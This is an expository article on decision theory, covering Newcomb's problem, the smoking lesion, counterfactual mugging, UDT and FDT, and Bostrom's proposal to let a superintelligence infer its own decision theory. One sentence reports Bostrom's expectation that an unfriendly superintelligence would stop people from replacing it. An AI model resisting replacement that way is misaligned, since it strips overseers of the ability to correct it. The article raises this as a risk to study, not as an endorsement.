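# Choosing a Superintelligence's Decision Theory: Bostrom's Proposal to Specify It Indirectly

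## What a decision theory is, and where the main theories disagree

A decision theory is a rule for working out which action is best, given what an agent believes and values. The rival theories agree on nearly every choice in ordinary life. They disagree on a small set of problems, such as those in which someone has predicted the agent's choice or a duplicate of the agent faces the same choice. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom warned that the builders of a machine far more capable than any human could make a catastrophic mistake in choosing its decision theory. He doubted that anyone could yet be confident which theory is right, and considered having the machine work that out itself.

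### Expected utility, and two ways to calculate it

The theories start from expected utility, which is the average value of an option's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Utility is a number for how much the agent wants an outcome, and it need not be proportional to money. The *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) describes a penniless person who can have $1 million for certain or a 50% chance of $3 million. The gamble has the higher average payout, $1.5 million, but the first million may matter to her far more than the next two. If her utilities are 0 for nothing, 1,000 for $1 million and 1,500 for $3 million, the sure million has an expected utility of 1,000 and the gamble only 750.

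The probabilities in this sum have to depend on the act. Suppose a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that in both cases she would have had more fun not studying, and that she therefore shouldn't study. She wrongly assumes that her chance of passing is the same whether or not she studies. In Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she doesn't. With Schwarz's values for fun and failure, the sum is 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

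Decision theorists agree about the student, but they disagree about whether the odds should vary with the act because of what the act would cause or because of what it would be evidence for.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) goes by the evidence. Choose the act that would be the best news, that is, the act *a* with the highest value of

E(V | a) = Σ P(o | a) · V(o)

where V(o) is the value of outcome *o*, the sum runs over all the outcomes, and P(o | a) is the ordinary conditional probability of *o* given that one does *a*.

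Causal decision theory (CDT) goes by effects. Choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility, that is, the act with the highest value of

E(V | do(a)) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · V(o)

The "do" marks an intervention, in which one imagines setting the act to *a* while leaving everything that the act does not cause exactly as it was. The philosopher Robert Stalnaker put this idea in an older form in a 1972 letter, and Gibbard and Harper (1978) developed it in print in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*. They held that a rational person asks, for each act she is weighing, what would happen if she performed it. Their formula replaces the probability of an outcome given the act with the probability that the sentence "if I were to do *a*, *o* would happen" is true.

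### Newcomb's problem

The two formulas agree in the student's case, since studying is evidence of passing only because it helps her pass. In 1960 the physicist William Newcomb devised a case where they disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

An agent faces two boxes. The open one holds $1,000, and the closed one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the closed box alone, or both. Earlier, a predictor with an excellent record forecast her choice and put the million in the closed box only if it expected her to take that box alone. She knows all of this.

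| | Forecast: closed box only | Forecast: both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Let the predictor be right 99% of the time, as in Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002), and let utility equal dollars. EDT's formula gives:

- closed box only: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

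So a follower of EDT takes one box, which has a much higher expected value. The predictor could be far less accurate than this without changing the choice. Readers who wrote to Scientific American about the puzzle calculated that one box has the higher expected value once the accuracy passes 50.05%, as Nozick reported in Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974).

Under CDT, the predictor's track record is irrelevant to the choice, because the agent cannot change a forecast that has already been made. If *p* is her probability that the million is in the closed box, then taking only that box is worth *p* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more whatever *p* is. This is an instance of dominance, the principle that one should take an option that does better than its rival whatever state the world is in.

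The case for taking one box is that nearly everyone who does so leaves with a million, while nearly everyone who takes both leaves with a thousand. If the only aim is money, it is hard to see what could be wrong with taking one box.

The best way to argue for taking both boxes is to imagine a friend who has looked inside the closed box and wants the agent to do well. Whether the box is empty or full, the friend will hope she takes both, because that gets her an extra $1,000. The agent therefore knows what the friend would advise without being told, and, as Schwarz points out, EDT recommends the opposite. EDT can also recommend paying to avoid information. Suppose the predictor will reveal the contents unless she pays $100,000. Once she has seen inside, even EDT recommends taking both boxes, and if she will end up taking both, the predictor has probably forecast that and left the closed box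 empty. With a 99% accurate predictor, she can expect $890,000 if she pays and about $11,000 if she doesn't, so under EDT she should pay.

Defenders of taking two boxes also have an answer to the point that one-boxers end up richer. People who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but buying a business-class ticket doesn't make anyone rich. Likewise, those who took one box and found a million had been offered a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000, and took the smaller sum. The comparison is imperfect, because a passenger's wealth doesn't depend on a forecast of where he will sit, whereas the contents of the closed box depend only on a forecast of the choice. Still, it shows that the two sides are asking different questions. Two-boxers ask which act is best given what is already in the boxes, while one-boxers ask which kind of chooser does best. According to the Stanford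 Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a supporter of CDT can grant that it would be rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box ahead of time, and still hold that the act of taking one box is irrational.

### The smoking lesion

Many philosophers reject EDT because its advice seems plainly bad in a medical case with the same structure as Newcomb's problem. EDT might look like the practical choice if Newcomb's problem were the only test.

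Suppose smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both cancer and the desire to smoke, so smokers get cancer more often. In Schwarz's version, smoking adds 1 to the agent's utility and cancer subtracts 10. The probability of cancer is 0.8 given that she smokes and 0.2 given that she doesn't. Under EDT, the expected utility of smoking is −9 × 0.8 + 1 × 0.2 = −7 and that of abstaining is −10 × 0.2 = −2, so she should abstain. But abstaining does nothing to prevent cancer. Under CDT she should smoke, because smoking makes her better off by 1 whether or not she has the lesion.

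Nozick had used a case like this against EDT from the start. A man does not know which of two men is his father. One of them carried a gene that causes a fatal disease and also inclines its bearers to scholarship. The son would enjoy an academic career more, but he takes up professional baseball because that choice would be evidence that he lacks the gene. In Gardner's column, Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild" and asked those who take one box how their own reasoning differs. He conceded that the challenge doesn't settle the matter, because whatever makes the baseball case clear and Newcomb's problem hard might also be a reason to decide them differently.

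EDT's defenders reply with the "tickle defence", which the philosopher Ellery Eells developed in the early 1980s. The lesion presumably influences the agent's choice through a desire, and she can notice that desire (the tickle) before she chooses. After that, smoking gives her no further evidence about the lesion. If her probability of cancer is now *c* whether or not she smokes, smoking is worth 1 − 10*c* and abstaining is worth −10*c*, so EDT also recommends smoking.

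The reply works only if the agent knows a good deal about her own mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, David Lewis and others objected that some agents do not know their own beliefs and desires, or do not act on them, and that a theory of rational choice ought to cover those agents too. Eells also applied the reasoning behind the reply to Newcomb's problem. An agent who knows the state of mind that the predictor read gets no further evidence about the prediction from her own choice, so she takes both boxes. Someone drawn to EDT by Newcomb's problem may not want that result. If the predictor knows more than the agent does about how she decides, her choice is still correlated with the prediction, and EDT still conflicts with CDT.

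### Two copies in a prisoner's dilemma

A Newcomb-type problem is any choice that correlates with something it does not cause, so these problems can arise even though no such predictor exists. Arbital's *Newcomblike decision problems* gives voting as perhaps the most realistic example, since a large electorate probably contains people who think much like the voter.

The clearest case is a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Two prisoners in separate cells must each confess or stay silent. If both confess, each serves five years, and if both stay silent, each serves one. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves eight. In this version the prisoners are exact copies, like two runs of one deterministic program on the same input, so they always make the same choice. Under EDT each stays silent, because silence means that the copy is silent too and the sentence is one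 year, while a confession means five. Under CDT each confesses and serves five years, because neither can affect what happens in the other cell, and confessing saves one year if the copy is silent and three if it confesses.

The prisoners don't have to be perfect copies. If each is 80% confident that the other will choose alike, EDT still favors silence, with an expected value of −2.4 years against −4 for confession. Gibbard and Harper pointed out in 1978, and Lewis in 1979, that such a game is Newcomb's problem for each player, with the other player's act in place of the closed box. The example is a stretch for people, but not for software that someone can copy and run twice.

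### Choosing a policy before the evidence comes in

Under both CDT and EDT, the agent first updates her beliefs on what she has observed and then picks the best act. In 2009, contributors to LessWrong, an online forum where AI is a major topic, began to question the first step.

Vladimir Nesov supplied the test case in *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). Omega, a perfectly honest being who can predict what anyone would do, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays her $10,000, but only if she would have paid the $100 on tails. She learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed tails, and must decide whether to pay.

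Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, and a policy of refusing has an expected value of zero. Once the coin has landed tails, paying loses $100 and gains nothing. CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, as the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* notes. CDT does so because paying causes nothing good, and EDT does so because paying isn't evidence of anything good to an agent who has already seen tails.

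Under updateless decision theory (UDT), an agent follows whatever policy looks best from the beliefs it had before making any observation, so she pays. The computer engineer Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, arrived at UDT by considering the position of an AI's decision algorithm, which has its own source code and an input containing all its memories and sensory data. The algorithm works out what would follow from each output it could return on this input. Changing the output changes it wherever the same computation runs, including in a copy in another cell and in a predictor's simulation. The algorithm adds up the results across every way the world might have been, and never sets the probability of a possible world to zero because its input seems to rule that world out. In Dai's version of the mugging, the AI begins with $100, so it expects to end with $5,050 by paying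 and $100 by refusing, the same difference of $4,950.

Dai soon revised the rule so that it ranks whole policies. In the notation of McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, a policy *f* assigns an output to every possible input, and its expected utility is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

where U(E) is the value of a complete history of the world, *E*, and M(f, E) is the probability of that history if the algorithm implements *f*. The agent finds the best policy once, before looking at any input, and then carries out whatever that policy assigns to the input it receives. The difficulty is in M. To fill it in, the agent must judge what would follow, as a matter of logic, from its own program having one output or another, and Dai left that job to a "mathematical intuition subroutine" that nobody knew how to build. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute later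 took up the problem, and their functional decision theory belongs to the same family.

Paying Omega is harder to accept than taking one box, because an agent who takes one box expects to be richer herself. In the mugging, as LessWrong's *Counterfactual Mugging* observes, the benefit goes to other possible selves, and the one who pays just loses $100. An agent can consistently take one box and refuse to pay Omega.

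The advice also depends heavily on which beliefs count as the starting point. Commenters under Nesov's post imagined a second being, No-mega, who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If the agent's prior probability of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is *q*, then paying is worth (1 − *q*) × $4,950 and refusing is worth *q* × $10,000, so the best policy is to refuse when *q* is above about one in three. One commenter replied that Omega has turned up, which makes No-mega a remote possibility. But lowering the probability of No-mega because Omega has turned up is updating, which UDT was supposed to avoid.

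### Where opinion stands

Nozick wrote in 1969 that people "seem to divide almost evenly" on Newcomb's problem, with each half thinking the other silly (quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem*). Philosophers were still divided in late 2020, when 1,785 of them completed a survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (Bourget and Chalmers, 2023). Of those who answered the question on Newcomb's problem, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31.2% accepted or leaned towards taking one, and the remaining 30% or so gave some other answer.

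Specialists favour two boxes by a much wider margin. Among the 48 decision theorists in the sample, 73% were for two boxes and 21% for one, according to the LessWrong post *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*. Scientific American's readers had preferred one box, with 89 of the first 148 to write in choosing it and 37 choosing both. The survey results don't show how many philosophers support each theory, because both EDT and UDT can lead to one box, an EDT supporter who accepts the tickle defence may take two, and the survey had no question about counterfactual mugging.

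## Bostrom's argument and the indirect proposal

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2014) lists four design choices that the builders of a superintelligence should be able to explain and justify. The first is goal content, which covers what the AI should pursue and how it should interpret the description of that goal. The second is decision theory, for which Bostrom names CDT, EDT and UDT as candidates. The third is epistemology, which covers the AI's prior probabilities (its degrees of belief before it has any evidence) and its other starting assumptions about the world. The fourth is ratification, or whether people should review the AI's plans before it acts on them.

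Most of the chapter concerns goal content, especially indirect ways of specifying it. One is coherent extrapolated volition, a 2004 proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The AI would do what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought further, so its makers wouldn't have to write down the right values themselves. Bostrom also considers specifying the AI's decision theory indirectly. He thinks a decision theory may be easier to specify directly than values are, but he still sees a substantial risk of error.

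In an endnote, Bostrom leaves open whether goals, decision theory and epistemology can be neatly separated. The counterfactual mugging is one reason to doubt that they can, because no one can predict what an AI running UDT will do in that problem without knowing its priors.

### Where the choice of theory would matter

Bostrom begins by arguing that the choice of decision theory could change what an AI does in a few situations with very high stakes. Several of his examples have the same structure as Newcomb's problem, though he doesn't mention it here.

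One case is trade with other superintelligent civilizations that the AI believes exist. Suppose neither side can affect or contact the other, but each can give up 1 unit of what it values to produce 3 units of what the other values. Under CDT, an AI that gives loses 1 unit and gains nothing. Under EDT, giving can be worthwhile if it is evidence that the other side, reasoning in a similar way, gives too. If the probability that the other side gives is 0.9 when the AI gives and 0.3 when it doesn't, the expected value of giving is higher by 3 × (0.9 − 0.3) − 1 = 0.8 units. CDT and EDT also disagree when many instances of one program are running, as in the prisoner's dilemma with copies.

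Extortion is also a Newcomb-type problem if the extortionist acts on a prediction. There is little point in threatening an agent that would never give in, so an extortionist may decide whether to threaten an AI by predicting its response. EDT has its own weakness in Evidential Blackmail, a case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). An EDT agent pays the blackmailer because paying is evidence that no scandal has occurred, even though paying can't change whether one has.

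Pascalian wagers and muggings are a different kind of problem. Suppose a stranger asks the AI for 5 units of value and promises 10¹⁵ units in return, and the AI thinks the chance that he will deliver is one in a trillion. The expected return is 1,000 units, so the AI should accept. CDT and EDT agree on this, because accepting causes the reward if the promise is true. If the promised reward is infinite, any probability above zero makes the expected utility infinite. A designer could cap how much the AI values anything, give it priors that discount extravagant promises, or have it ignore tiny probabilities. Only the last would clearly change its decision theory, which is another sign that the components overlap.

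Bostrom's remaining example is an AI that doesn't know which moral theory is right. It needs a rule for deciding how to act when the theories conflict, and it will also need such a rule if it is unsure which decision theory is right.

He then argues that the theories may have flaws nobody has noticed, because many of the known complications came to light only recently. Nesov posed the counterfactual mugging, and Bostrom published his own article on Pascal's mugging, just five years before the book appeared. More problems have turned up since. In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz discusses two papers from 2021 suggesting that CDT gives bad advice when an agent makes several choices in a row.

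Finally, a flawed theory might cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Bostrom gives no probability for this and doesn't describe how it would happen. Elsewhere in the book, he explains that a mistake could be permanent because he expects an unfriendly superintelligence to stop people from replacing it.

A flaw might also be hard to catch beforehand. An AI could do well in ordinary tests, where the theories agree, and still go badly wrong in a rare case. Bostrom has a similar worry about epistemology, but he is more hopeful there because enough evidence tends to reduce moderate differences in starting beliefs. Evidence about the world won't settle a disagreement over decision theory in the same way, since two agents can agree on every fact about Newcomb's boxes and still choose differently.

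If a superintelligence would face at least one of these situations, a builder can't dismiss the choice of theory as a technicality, though none of this shows that a catastrophe is likely. The situation involving copies is the most plausible, since software is easy to copy.

### Making money from a predictable agent

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) gives a worked example of the kind of exploitation that Bostrom only mentions. A seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy. Both think her predictions are right 75% of the time.

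Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding the $3, so under EDT buying is worth 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and he declines. Under CDT, he estimates how likely each box is to be full without treating his own choice as evidence. Let *p*₀, *p*₁ and *p*₂ be his probabilities that she predicted no purchase, a purchase of box 1 and a purchase of box 2. Box 1 is full unless she predicted that he would buy it, so its probability of being full is *p*₀ + *p*₂. For box 2, the probability is *p*₀ + *p*₁. These add up to 1 + *p*₀, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. Under CDT, buying that box is worth at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50, so he buys a box, even though once he has paid he will agree with the seller that it is probably empty.

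The seller doesn't need to be very accurate. If she is right only 55% of the time, she can put in $2.10 instead of $3. One box still has an expected gain of at least 5 cents under CDT's formula, but the buyer loses about 5.5 cents on average.

Oesterheld and Conitzer then turn the average loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers to cancel the sale for $0.20. A buyer who follows CDT expects to buy a box on Tuesday and lose $0.25 on average, so he pays, although he could have kept all his money by refusing both offers. Someone who takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem only misses out on a prize, but this buyer loses money he already had, so other people have a reason to put him in that position.

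A defender of CDT can reply that a rational buyer would toss a coin to choose a box. If the seller can't predict the coin, the buyer makes money on average. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) raises the related possibility that an offer like this can't be set up as described, but leaves the question open. Oesterheld and Conitzer answer that CDT never gives the buyer a reason to prefer the coin to simply picking a box. They add that a deterministic program can't be unpredictable to someone who has its source code. The coin is therefore a better defence for people than for an AI.

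Another reply is that CDT isn't the only theory whose followers will pay to avoid their own later choices, since a follower of EDT will pay to keep the contents of Newcomb's boxes hidden. Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that EDT is inconsistent over time in such cases. But there the agent's view changes because it sees what is in the boxes between its two choices, and nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday.

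A causal theorist can also amend the theory so that the buyer considers several sets of probabilities, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and one on which box 2 is, and judges each option by the set that gives it the lowest expected value. He would then buy neither box, but he would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. So the example defeats the usual form of CDT but not every causal theory. It still supports Bostrom's worry, because an AI built on textbook CDT in 2014 would have been open to a scheme published seven years later.

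### Having the AI find the theory

Under Bostrom's indirect proposal, the makers would tell the AI how to identify the right decision theory without naming it. He calls this theory D and defines it as the one the makers would have wanted the AI to use if they had thought long and hard about the question. The AI would work out what D is and then adopt it.

D depends on what the makers would want, so the proposal requires the makers to end up agreeing, but it doesn't require one theory to be objectively correct. Decision theorists still disagree about Newcomb's problem after half a century of argument, and more thought might lead different people to different theories. Bostrom asks whose wishes should count in coherent extrapolated volition, but he doesn't raise the same question about D.

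Before it knows what D is, the AI must also choose which arguments to examine, how much computing power to spend on them and when to stop. It needs an interim decision theory, D′, to make these choices.

Making D′ simply CDT or EDT could leave the AI with no reason to search for D. *The Evidentialist's Wager*, by MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues, illustrates the problem with a version of Newcomb's problem in which the prizes are doses of a cure, with one dose in the open box and either ten or none in the closed one. For $5, the agent can first read a book from the year 10,000 that settles which decision theory is right. Under CDT, buying the book and then taking both boxes is worse than just taking both, and under EDT, buying it and then taking one box is worse than just taking one. Neither theory gives her a reason to find out whether it is true, even with lives at stake. To search for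 D, an AI would need some other reason, such as a goal of finding it or a D′ that took its uncertainty into account.

### Weighing the candidates by their probability

Bostrom suggests that D′ might be a mixture of the AI's current hypotheses about D, weighted by the probability the AI assigns to each. As the AI learned more, the weights would shift towards the right theory. He notes that nobody knows how to do this in a fully general way.

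With two candidates, the simplest version averages their verdicts. If *c* is the AI's credence in EDT and the rest of its credence is in CDT, the value of an act *a* is

MEV(a) = c · E(V | a) + (1 − c) · E(V | do(a))

where MEV stands for "meta expected value". In Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, and *p* again standing for the probability that the million is in the closed box, the figures are:

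| | Value under EDT | Value under CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Take the closed box only | $990,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $11,000 | *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 |
| Advantage of the closed box only | $979,000 | −$1,000 |

The mixture favours taking one box when *c* × $979,000 is greater than (1 − *c*) × $1,000, which is true when *c* is above about 0.1%. An AI that was 99.8% confident in CDT would therefore take one box, contrary to CDT, because much more money is at stake if EDT is right.

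Suppose the closed box may hold a million doses of a cure and the open one holds a stick of gum. Even someone fairly sure of CDT might hesitate to risk the doses for the gum. MacAskill and colleagues report that people in an experiment were more likely to take one box when the stakes were higher for EDT than for CDT. MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, argues that accounting for uncertainty between the theories strengthens the case for CDT, because if even a small credence in EDT is enough to justify taking one box, the feeling that one should do so is only weak evidence for EDT.

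But under the mixture, a theory the agent thinks unlikely can almost entirely determine her choices. Suppose again that the boxes contain doses of a cure, each of which saves a life. With a 99% accurate predictor, 8.8 lives are at stake under EDT and one under CDT, so an agent with 1% credence in EDT takes both boxes. Suppose also that many other people face the same problem, and that her taking one box is evidence that each of them will too, raising the probability by one percentage point. This raises the stakes under EDT but not under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues calculate that about 1,025 such people are enough to make her take one box. If the universe is infinite, any credence in EDT above zero is enough, on some ways of comparing infinite totals.

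An altruistic AI that used the mixture might therefore follow EDT nearly all the time, however much it doubted EDT. A far-fetched theory with a probability of one in a billion could determine its choices in the same way if the stakes under that theory were high enough. D′ would then have the same weakness as an agent that gives in to Pascal's mugging.

These sums also assume that a dollar under EDT counts for as much as a dollar under CDT. MacAskill and colleagues defend this assumption because the two theories start from the same values and differ only over which probabilities to use. To answer the possible objection that a common scale rigs the result in favour of EDT, they describe a case in which the agent has an evil twin, who faces the same choice for half as much money and will give his winnings to a cause that undoes her good work. Under EDT, the agent can expect to raise $9,600 more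 for charity by taking one box, but her twin's matching choice cancels half of that and leaves $4,800. Under CDT, $10,000 is still at stake, so the common scale favours CDT in this case.

A common scale is harder to find when other theories are included. In the counterfactual mugging, the policy of paying is worth $4,950 under UDT, while paying loses $100 under CDT and EDT. If these amounts are comparable, about 2% credence in UDT is enough to make the AI pay. But UDT's figure includes winnings from a coin toss that the AI already knows it has lost, and a follower of CDT could reasonably deny that they should count. Some theories don't produce a figure at all. According to one revision of CDT, an agent should choose only an act that still looks best once she knows she will choose it. An act either passes or fails this test, so there is no figure to multiply by the theory's probability.

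Even with a common scale, the AI might doubt that it should average the theories rather than follow the one it thinks most likely. An AI with 99.8% credence in CDT takes one box if it averages and both boxes if it follows the most likely theory. It could divide its credence between these two rules, but then it would need a further rule for combining them, which it could also doubt. MacAskill and colleagues call this regress a major challenge and assume for the sake of argument that it has a solution. The AI's builders would have to end the regress by choosing a rule themselves, and the indirect approach was meant to avoid such choices.

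### Starting with something simpler

Bostrom's main worry about the search is that the AI might do something irreversible before it finds D. For instance, it might rewrite itself to run permanently on a flawed theory, make a binding commitment to an extortionist, or stake everything on a Pascalian wager.

He therefore suggests that the seed AI, the early system that will improve itself into a superintelligence, start with a simple decision theory that its makers hope is dependable. He calls this restricted rationality. The theory ignores esoteric considerations, even ones that may turn out to be legitimate, and is replaced by the indirectly specified theory once certain conditions hold. Such an AI might disregard probabilities below some threshold and civilizations for which it has no direct evidence. It would miss some opportunities, but it could presumably pursue many of them later, whereas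 it couldn't undo a disastrous commitment.

Bostrom says that whether and how this could work is an open research question. He doesn't specify the conditions for the switch. Ignoring esoteric considerations also wouldn't remove every Newcomb-type problem. A seed AI might routinely run as many copies, and anyone who obtained its code could make it the offer of two boxes that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe. The makers would have to decide how the starting theory should handle such cases, about which CDT and EDT disagree.

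In another endnote, Bostrom suggests that the AI's values might compensate for a faulty decision theory. Under coherent extrapolated volition, people's idealized selves would know which decision theory the AI was using, and they could choose values that made it behave well anyway.

The two copies in the prisoner's dilemma show how this could work. Under CDT, each confesses because that shortens its own sentence. Suppose instead that each wants to minimize the total years they both serve. If one copy stays silent, the total is two years if the other also stays silent and eight if it confesses. If one copy confesses, the total is eight years if the other stays silent and ten if it also confesses. Staying silent gives a lower total in both cases, so each copy now stays silent under CDT and the theory's flaw does no harm.

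The same change doesn't help in Newcomb's problem, because under CDT an AI that wants money for other people still expects to get them $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Its values would have to include something more contrived, such as a preference for taking one box that outweighs the extra $1,000. Bostrom claims only that well-implemented values might compensate for some errors. The idea is also circular, since the AI would be using its faulty decision theory while working out what those values should be.

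## MIRI's work on logical decision theory

In 2014 Bostrom described timeless decision theory and UDT as still under development. Both grew out of discussions between contributors to LessWrong and researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded. Both are logical decision theories, which treat a choice as the output of a computation that may also run elsewhere.

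Yudkowsky set out timeless decision theory in 2010. An agent who follows it chooses as if she were determining the output of the abstract computation that she implements. She takes one box in Newcomb's problem but smokes in the smoking lesion case. Gibbard and Harper had argued that no rational agent could consistently do both. Yudkowsky replied that the two problems differ even by CDT's standards. A follower of CDT would sign a binding contract to take one box if she could sign before the predictor made its forecast, because signing would make the million much more likely to be there. She would refuse to sign a binding contract not to smoke, because signing would not lower her risk of cancer.

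An agent following timeless decision theory still updates on what she sees before she chooses, so she refuses to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Updateless decision theory (UDT) dropped that step. In 2017 MIRI introduced a third name, functional decision theory (FDT). In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI recalls that the name referred to approaches like UDT and probably not to timeless decision theory.

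### The decision as the output of a function

Two working calculators on opposite sides of the world will both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048, although neither affects the other. Both displays depend on the same mathematical function, a link that *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) calls subjunctive dependence. If both calculators happen to be pink, their colours are not linked in this way, since one could have been green without any change to the other.

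Under FDT, an agent regards her decision as the output of a function that takes in her beliefs and observations and returns an act. She asks which output of that function would have the best results. Let F be her decision function and *x* what she has observed. The three theories then tell her to choose the act *a* with the highest value of:

- EDT: E(V | x, a)
- CDT: E(V | x, do(a))
- FDT: E(V | do(F(x) = a))

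FDT differs from CDT in two ways. First, the agent intervenes on the function's output instead of the physical act, so a copy's choice or a predictor's forecast changes with it, as under UDT. Second, her observation *x* appears only inside F(x). It determines which output she considers, but she doesn't discard the possibilities it rules out.

In Newcomb's problem, FDT therefore gives the same figures as EDT and recommends taking one box. In the smoking lesion case, it agrees with CDT and recommends smoking. The lesion doesn't compute or model the agent's decision function, so her chance of cancer is the same whatever the function returns. All three theories agree whenever an act is correlated only with things it causes.

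### Parfit's hitchhiker and XOR blackmail

CDT and EDT both do badly in a problem called Parfit's hitchhiker. An agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the deal, but detects lies with 99% accuracy. Dying would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000.

Once she is in the city, CDT and EDT both recommend keeping the money, just as they recommend refusing to pay Omega. An agent who knows she will keep the money can't honestly promise to pay, so the driver will probably leave her behind.

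Under FDT she considers what her decision function returns given the input "I have reached the city". If it returns "pay", the driver believes her promise 99% of the time, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If it returns "refuse", the driver disbelieves her 99% of the time, and her expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. She makes this comparison at the cash machine, when she is no longer in danger of dying in the desert, and she pays because paying has the lower expected loss. She acts as though she had signed a binding contract to pay, which followers of CDT and EDT would have accepted if someone had offered them one in time.

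FDT and EDT recommend different actions in XOR blackmail ("XOR" is short for "exclusive or"). An agent hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who never errs or lies finds out whether the rumour is true, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000, but only if exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay on receiving the letter, or there are termites and she won't pay. The letter explains all this.

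| | Termites | No termites |
|---|---|---|
| She would pay | No letter, loses $1,000,000 | Letter, loses $1,000 |
| She would refuse | Letter, loses $1,000,000 | No letter, loses nothing |

When the letter arrives, a follower of EDT pays for the same reason as in Evidential Blackmail: paying is evidence of good news, in this case that the house is sound. She compares a loss of $1,000 with a loss of $1,000,000. The tickle defence doesn't help, because she would pay even if she knew her own mind perfectly.

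Under FDT she compares the rows of the table. If *t* is the probability of termites, being someone who pays costs her an extra $1,000 × (1 − *t*) on average, so she refuses. CDT also recommends refusing, because paying can't change whether the house has termites.

In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and the agent $1,000,000 each, unless the agent sends her $1,000. She starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Once it is running, followers of both CDT and EDT pay, which makes them good targets. Under FDT, the right choice depends on how often the blackmailer wrongly expects someone to pay. If she makes that mistake 0.09% of the time, an agent who refuses loses $900 on average and an agent who pays loses $1,000, so it is better to refuse. If the error rate is above 0.1%, it is better to pay.

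### What would follow if a function returned something else

To use FDT's formula, the agent has to work out what would happen if F(x) were "refuse", even if F(x) is in fact "pay". A function's output on a given input is a mathematical fact, so in that case she is asking what would follow from something as impossible as 6288 + 1048 = 3159. Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, notes that a good deterministic procedure must consider such questions about every option it rejects. These questions are known as logical counterfactuals, and nobody has a satisfactory theory of them.

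Ordinary logic does not help, because everything follows from a contradiction. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), gives the example of the usual proof that there is no largest prime, which supposes that there is one and derives an absurdity. If FDT's suppositions worked this way, supposing that F returned "two boxes" would imply that the closed box is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square. Schwarz adds that the agent's probabilities would no longer be coherent, because she would remain certain of basic arithmetic, which implies that her supposition is false.

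Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the difficulty is technical. Mathematicians reason comfortably about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, and people often manage to think about how someone else's prediction depends on their choice. Useful rules of thumb therefore exist, but a programmer still wouldn't know from this what to write. In their own formula, Yudkowsky and Soares avoid the problem by assuming that someone has already given the agent a graph of all the relevant dependencies, including logical ones.

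MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, ask how an agent could learn such a graph. It could learn the graph for EDT by watching similar agents and recording how they fared, and the graph for CDT by randomly assigning acts to similar agents in an experiment. It would need to know, for FDT, how the world would look if every existing copy of its code had compiled differently, and nobody can say how to find that out, even in principle.

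They also show that FDT combines two separate ideas: evaluating policies without updating, and treating logical dependence as a kind of causation. An updateless version of CDT takes one box in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, which has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker. But it still recommends confessing in the prisoner's dilemma with a copy, where only the second idea helps. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that an updateless version of EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. It needs only ordinary conditional probabilities, and it seems to disagree with FDT only in cases that philosophers suspect are badly defined, such as the smoking lesion. On this view, the calculations for the hitchhiker and XOR blackmail don't require solving the problem of logical counterfactuals.

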